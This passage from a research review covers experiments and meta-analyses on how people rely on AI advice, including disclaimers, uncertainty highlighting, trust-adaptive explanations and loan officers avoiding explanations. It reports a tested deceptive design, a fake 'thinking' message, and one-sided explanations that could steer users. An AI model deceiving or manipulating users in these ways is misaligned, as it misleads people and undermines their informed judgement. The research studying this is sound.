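Other designs try to protect users' judgement by slowing them down. In the main early example, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people use AI advice to make meals healthier, and tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick agreement with the AI. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

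*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three later designs on 400 people. Participants answered two difficult law-school questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. About half of the advice on the law-school questions was deliberately wrong.

A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw the advice with red and pink highlighting on the words the model was least certain about. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to infer the answer. The table shows the results for the law-school questions, counting only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

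| Design | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people significantly more likely to reject wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more correct advice, although those differences could be due to chance. Whether these designs help therefore depends on how often the AI is right when it and the user disagree. If the figures are accurate, leaving the answer implicit leads people to reject 19 more of every 100 pieces of wrong advice and accept eight fewer of every 100 pieces of correct advice. These effects balance when the AI is right in about 70% of disagreements, or about 56% for highlighting. Above those rates, each design would cause more inappropriate decisions than it prevented.

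The disclaimer did better, with the ratio of correct to wrong advice followed rising from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). It is promising but unproven, because this was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons of this kind, nine of which came from the estimation task. If the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about 46% of the time. None of the designs significantly changed participants' final accuracy on the law-school questions compared with ordinary advice.

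The warning might also stop working with repetition, a possibility that Bo and colleagues raise and compare to alert fatigue. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, while a chatbot user may see the same warning thousands of times.

The implicit design had the clearest drawback. In the estimation task, it left out the last step of the calculation, so participants had to do the arithmetic to find GPT-4o's recommendation. They ignored unhelpful advice in 43% of cases, compared with 15% for ordinary advice, but they moved towards helpful advice in only 67% of cases, compared with 91%. The time they spent on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer, nearly doubled. Some people seem to have ignored good advice because of the extra work, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

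Highlighting lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was, and of how confident it made them. The highlighting may have been hard to interpret. The model's certainty about a word can be low because several synonyms would fit, even when the claim is sound, and a reader can't tell from the red highlighting whether the fact or only the wording is uncertain.

Participants' confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they had handled the advice well. On the law-school questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. Only the disclaimer group gained less confidence from accepting wrong advice than from accepting correct advice.

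All four groups in Bo and colleagues' study had to answer before seeing the advice, which is one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions. The results therefore show what the new designs add for people who have already thought about the problem. The designs may have different effects on people who ask a chatbot first. Other experiments found that requiring an answer first can itself lead people to reject good advice.

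### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

A warning or delay for everyone also slows down people who already doubt the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested adapting the help to each user's trust in the system at that moment. Lay people answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. In each of 30 cases, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

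In most of the experiments, the AI was a simulation that was right in either 71% or 64% of cases. Trust strongly affected what people did when they disagreed with the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then had GPT-4o write explanations. The system showed reasons for its recommendation when a user's trust was below 5, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was above 8. The supporting reasons reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, and the opposing reasons reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Accuracy rose in both situations. Showing supporting reasons every time worked less well and lowered the doctors' accuracy.

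A smaller experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model from 2024, instead of the simulation. Each group had 30 lay people, and the table shows how they handled advice they initially disagreed with.

| Outcome | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
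| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These improvements are large, but the comparison has weaknesses. People shown supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the delay may have caused part of the benefit. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. The comparison also covered only moments of low or high trust. Because an explanation can change how often a person has such moments, the groups may have differed in which people contributed most of the low-trust cases.

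Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be appropriate when an AI is much more accurate than its user. Suppose the AI is right in 95% of its disagreements with a user. If opposing reasons lowered the user's acceptance of wrong recommendations by 14 percentage points, they would prevent 0.7 errors per 100 disagreements. But if they also lowered acceptance of correct recommendations by just 0.8 points, they would cause more errors than they prevented.

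The method also requires a measure of how much people trust the system, but outside an experiment they won't rate their trust after every decision. The researchers tried five ways of estimating it from past interactions. The best estimates correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (0.51), and none of the five reliably identified moments of low or high trust. In real use, people may also never learn whether a recommendation was right, so their trust may change for reasons the system can't observe.

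Explanations adapted to a user's trust are also one-sided, because the system shows a doubtful user only reasons in favour of its recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is correct. The method is meant to improve decisions, but a bank could use it to reassure customers who hesitate to buy its own fund. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against such uses and recommend telling people that the system is tracking their trust. They did not compare users who knew about the tracking with users who did not, so the method might work less well once people know.

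They also tested a deceptive design. When trust was low, the system showed users a ten-second message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra work. The message didn't improve their decisions, and it would count as manipulation under either definition because it gave people a false reason to take the advice more seriously.

### When people would rather not know

Designers could instead let users choose whether to see an explanation. This respects their wishes, but they may have reasons to avoid information that matters to someone else. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested this with real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Participants acted as loan officers and could look at an AI's predictions of which borrowers were likely to default. Some received a bonus that depended on repayment, while others had no financial interest in the result.

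According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. About 80% chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the ratings. They were less likely to look at the explanations, especially when they knew the explanations might involve race and gender. In one version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

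They had a financial reason to skip the explanations. When explanations revealed that the AI had penalized women or borrowers who were not white, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. By skipping the explanation, they could follow the AI and keep the expected bonus without knowingly discriminating. The difference between the two pay schemes almost disappeared when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of race and gender, so impatience with extra reading alone did not cause it.

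This kind of avoidance explains only part of the low demand, because more than half of the participants skipped explanations overall and the bonus accounted for only about 10 points of that. A second experiment, which had no conflict between profit and fairness, suggests that people underestimate how useful an explanation will be.

In that experiment, the AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the AI's warning if it was based on the gap, but not otherwise. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose (by 23.7%) only when the researchers guided them through this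 reasoning.

A button that offers an explanation therefore doesn't ensure an informed choice. Showing the explanation automatically would make it harder for loan officers to avoid evidence of discrimination, but it could also persuade them to accept more bad recommendations. A lender could instead send the explanations to an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on repayment, or to the borrowers themselves. Under Article 86, a rejected borrower can ask for an explanation whether or not the loan officer wanted to see one.

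## What reviews that pool many studies find

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest effect, and their results often conflict. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, which usually gives a more precise estimate than any single one. Researchers have published meta-analyses on whether explanations improve decisions, whether they raise trust, and how persuasive language models are.

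### How a meta-analysis combines results

One experiment may measure accuracy as a percentage and another may measure trust on a seven-point scale. To put them on a common scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary:

effect size = (average with explanations − average without) ÷ standard deviation

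Most of the reviews below measure effect size with Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The researchers then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to more precise experiments. They also report I², the percentage of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce.

Effect sizes can be misleading about practical benefits. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) reports an effect size of 0.50 for an experiment in which explanations raised accuracy by six percentage points, and 1.36 for another in which they raised it by eight. The second effect size is so much larger because participants in that experiment had more similar scores.

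Researchers could also pool how often people follow recommendations, but the result wouldn't show whether those recommendations were right. Suppose that in two experiments the AI is right half the time, and without an explanation people follow 60% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. In the first experiment, an explanation leads people to follow 80% of the right ones, with no change for the wrong ones. In the second, it leads them to follow 60% of the wrong ones, with no change for the right ones. Overall compliance rises from 50% to 60% in both, so the pooled result is a consistent rise of ten points. Yet in a task with two options, accuracy rises from 60% to 70% in the first experiment and falls from 60% to 50% in the second.

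### Explanations and accuracy

Schemmer and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of whether explanations improve decisions, using nine articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, updated it with 27. Both measured accuracy on tasks in which people choose between set answers. The table gives effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals.

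| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| **AI with explanation, compared with prediction alone** | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Number of comparisons | 11 | 68 |
| I² | 57% | 50% |
| **AI with explanation, compared with no AI** | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Number of comparisons | 33 | 38 |
| I² | 85% | 86% |

The two estimates of what explanations add are almost the same. Only Haag's is statistically significant, mainly because Haag had far more participants (7,706, compared with 999). Most of the benefit of AI help seems to come from the recommendation itself.

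In most of the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was between 5 and 12 percentage points. If it is 10 points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations raises accuracy by 0.9 points, or about one more correct decision in every 110.

Even this average may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so it was no longer clearly different from zero.

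The type of explanation made no detectable difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which factors or parts of an image mattered, 0.07 for those that show similar examples and −0.02 for those that state what would have changed the AI's answer, differences that could easily be due to chance (p = .49). Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type. The maze and law-school experiments are consistent with this, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

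Haag also could not test whether the effect depended on the AI's accuracy, because too few studies reported accuracy or it varied too little. This is a serious gap, because the benefit of following the AI's recommendations more often depends on how accurate they are.

The two meta-analyses also treat stated confidence differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted it as an explanation, and in two of their 11 comparisons it was the only explanation. Haag counted a prediction with a confidence score as AI help without an explanation. Some of Haag's comparisons, like Bansal and colleagues' experiments, therefore measure only what an explanation adds to stated confidence.

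### People with AI, compared with the better of the two

People can do better with an AI than alone and still do worse than the AI would by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Across more than 100 experimental studies, the combination did worse, with an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people.

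Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, with almost entirely new studies. AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra found the studies, read them and extracted the results, and the analysis is updated automatically as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. A separate agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, checked samples of this work. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers.

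People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Heterogeneity was high for both estimates (I² about 93%). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20, which was still statistically significant. Better models had therefore not eliminated the shortfall, at least in studies that had passed peer review by the time of the analysis.

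People gained most over working alone when the AI was stronger than they were. This fits the 2024 finding that human-AI combinations perform worse than the better of the two alone. People who mostly follow a much better AI gain a lot, but they still do worse than the AI alone because they reject some of its correct advice.

The comparison with the better partner is also slightly too strict. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the combination then has to beat that score. In addition, only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis measured how the AI did alone, so a reader can't tell from the others whether people would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

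In the 2026 analysis, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = .002). Haag found a small effect by comparing people with and without explanations within the same experiment. The 2026 analysis compared different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had a stronger AI or an easier task, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict. It also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

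### Explanations and trust

The pooled link between explanations and trust is clearer. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI, and found an average correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), so explainability accounts for about 4% of the differences in trust. In a study where half the people saw explanations and half did not, this correlation would correspond to an effect size of about 0.40, more than four times Haag's effect on accuracy.

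The narrow interval shows only that the average is precise. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the true correlation in a single study could be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. The correlation may overstate the effect of explanations because, in studies that asked people to rate both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it, those who liked the system may have given high ratings for both.

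Results for clinicians are more mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations raised trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two, depending on how complex and coherent the explanations were. The studies were too different to combine into an average effect, and all had at least a moderate risk of bias.

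Counting studies this way gives each the same weight, although one of the three with no effect had two physicians and another had more than 200. The five positive studies are also weak evidence that explanations cause trust. In the largest, a survey of 295 physicians, those who considered AI results more explainable were more willing to trust and use them, but enthusiasm about AI might explain both answers.

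In one of the studies with varied results, the 41 clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them recognize incorrect recommendations. Some clinicians also skipped long or repetitive explanations.

A later review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and improved their diagnostic performance in 23 of 34. The second figure looks much better than Haag's result, but many of these studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after AI help, so the gain may come from the AI's diagnosis rather than the explanation. Counting improvements also gives a gain of about two points, such as from 78.8% to 80.9%, the same weight as a much larger one.

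### Language models compared with human persuaders

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies in which language models and people tried to persuade others. The studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 effect sizes. The average difference was 0.02 in favour of the models, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09 and an I² of 76%.

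Language models were about as persuasive as people on average, although results differed a lot between studies. The comparison was with human persuaders rather than with no persuasion, so this finding doesn't mean that the models fail to persuade people.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the differences with a statistical model that included the language model, the topic and whether the participant could reply. It found that conversations were more persuasive than single messages by 0.49. But it estimated six numbers from 12 results, so it may have fit chance patterns. It also can't reliably separate the effect of conversation from the effects of the language model and the topic, because all the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 studies used single messages and all the Claude studies used conversations. With GPT-4, the conversations were about politics and the single messages were about health.

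The average is also out of date, because the newest model in it is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. In the later experiment with British fundraisers, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give more than professional canvassers did. Only one of the 12 results measured behavior. Ten measured attitudes or ratings of the message, and one measured intentions, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about compliance.

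### Why the reviews can all be right

Explanations can raise trust noticeably and accuracy only slightly, because people who trust an AI more may follow more of its wrong advice as well as its right advice. If an explanation raises compliance with right and wrong recommendations by the same amount, r, the formula given earlier simplifies to:

change in accuracy = (2p − 1)·r

If an AI is right in 75% of cases and people follow more of its recommendations without getting better at telling which are right, their accuracy rises by half a percentage point for each extra percentage point of recommendations they follow. An average gain of 0.9 points could therefore come from people following 1.8 points more of the recommendations. Haag's result is consistent with this, but also with people judging recommendations better in some experiments and no better in others.

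Fok and Weld raise the same problem in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), as Bansal and colleagues did in 2021. Schemmer and colleagues found evidence in several of the articles they reviewed that people accepted more AI advice, but in only one that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. They warn that increasing acceptance alone could amount to manipulating people into following an AI blindly.

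A small average effect can also result from effects in opposite directions. In two experiments from the same article, people saw the rules behind an AI's prediction. Average accuracy fell from 63.9% to 60.0% when they predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and rose from 70% to 73% when they predicted people's incomes, although the rise could be due to chance. From their pooled results, Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. A designer who relied on the average of 0.07 could therefore miss a substantial benefit or harm.

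Haag's larger set suggests that such extremes are uncommon. Leaving out five unusual results reduced I² from 50% to 15%, but the average effect stayed at about 0.10. Most explanations in those experiments may have made little difference, and a few may have helped or harmed a lot.

Reviews that looked directly at appropriate reliance found that explanations and other designs did not consistently improve it. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, appropriate reliance improved in seven, worsened in five and showed no clear change in six. The medical review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that clinicians who trusted AI more were consistently more likely to accept its recommendations, but that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Wrong advice substantially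 reduced their performance, and explanations occasionally made them more likely to accept it.

### What the reviews can't answer

None of these meta-analyses estimates how the amount of information affects decisions. The medical imaging review mentions just one study in which more levels of explanation had no significant effect on trust. Haag left out decision time and mental load, so the pooled results can't show whether an explanation was worth the effort of reading it.

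The reviews also lack evidence on long-term effects. Hölbling and colleagues note that most persuasion studies use a single, simplified encounter, and *AutoAnalysis* can't show whether people learn from working with AI or lose skills. Over months, people could learn from an explanation that has little effect in one session, or they could stop reading it.

The evidence on explanations comes mostly from studies of older systems. Haag did not set out to cover prose written by language models, which had some of the largest effects, good and bad, in individual experiments. *AutoAnalysis* does cover generative AI, but its comparison of explanations isn't based on random assignment.

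The participants may also differ from the people who use AI at work. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited through online task platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did. The averages may therefore not apply to experienced staff.

A more useful meta-analysis would estimate separate effects on how often people follow right and wrong recommendations, and record how accurate each AI was. Designers could then put the two effects into the accuracy formula for their own system. Experimenters would have to publish how often people followed each kind of recommendation, including in the group that saw only the prediction.
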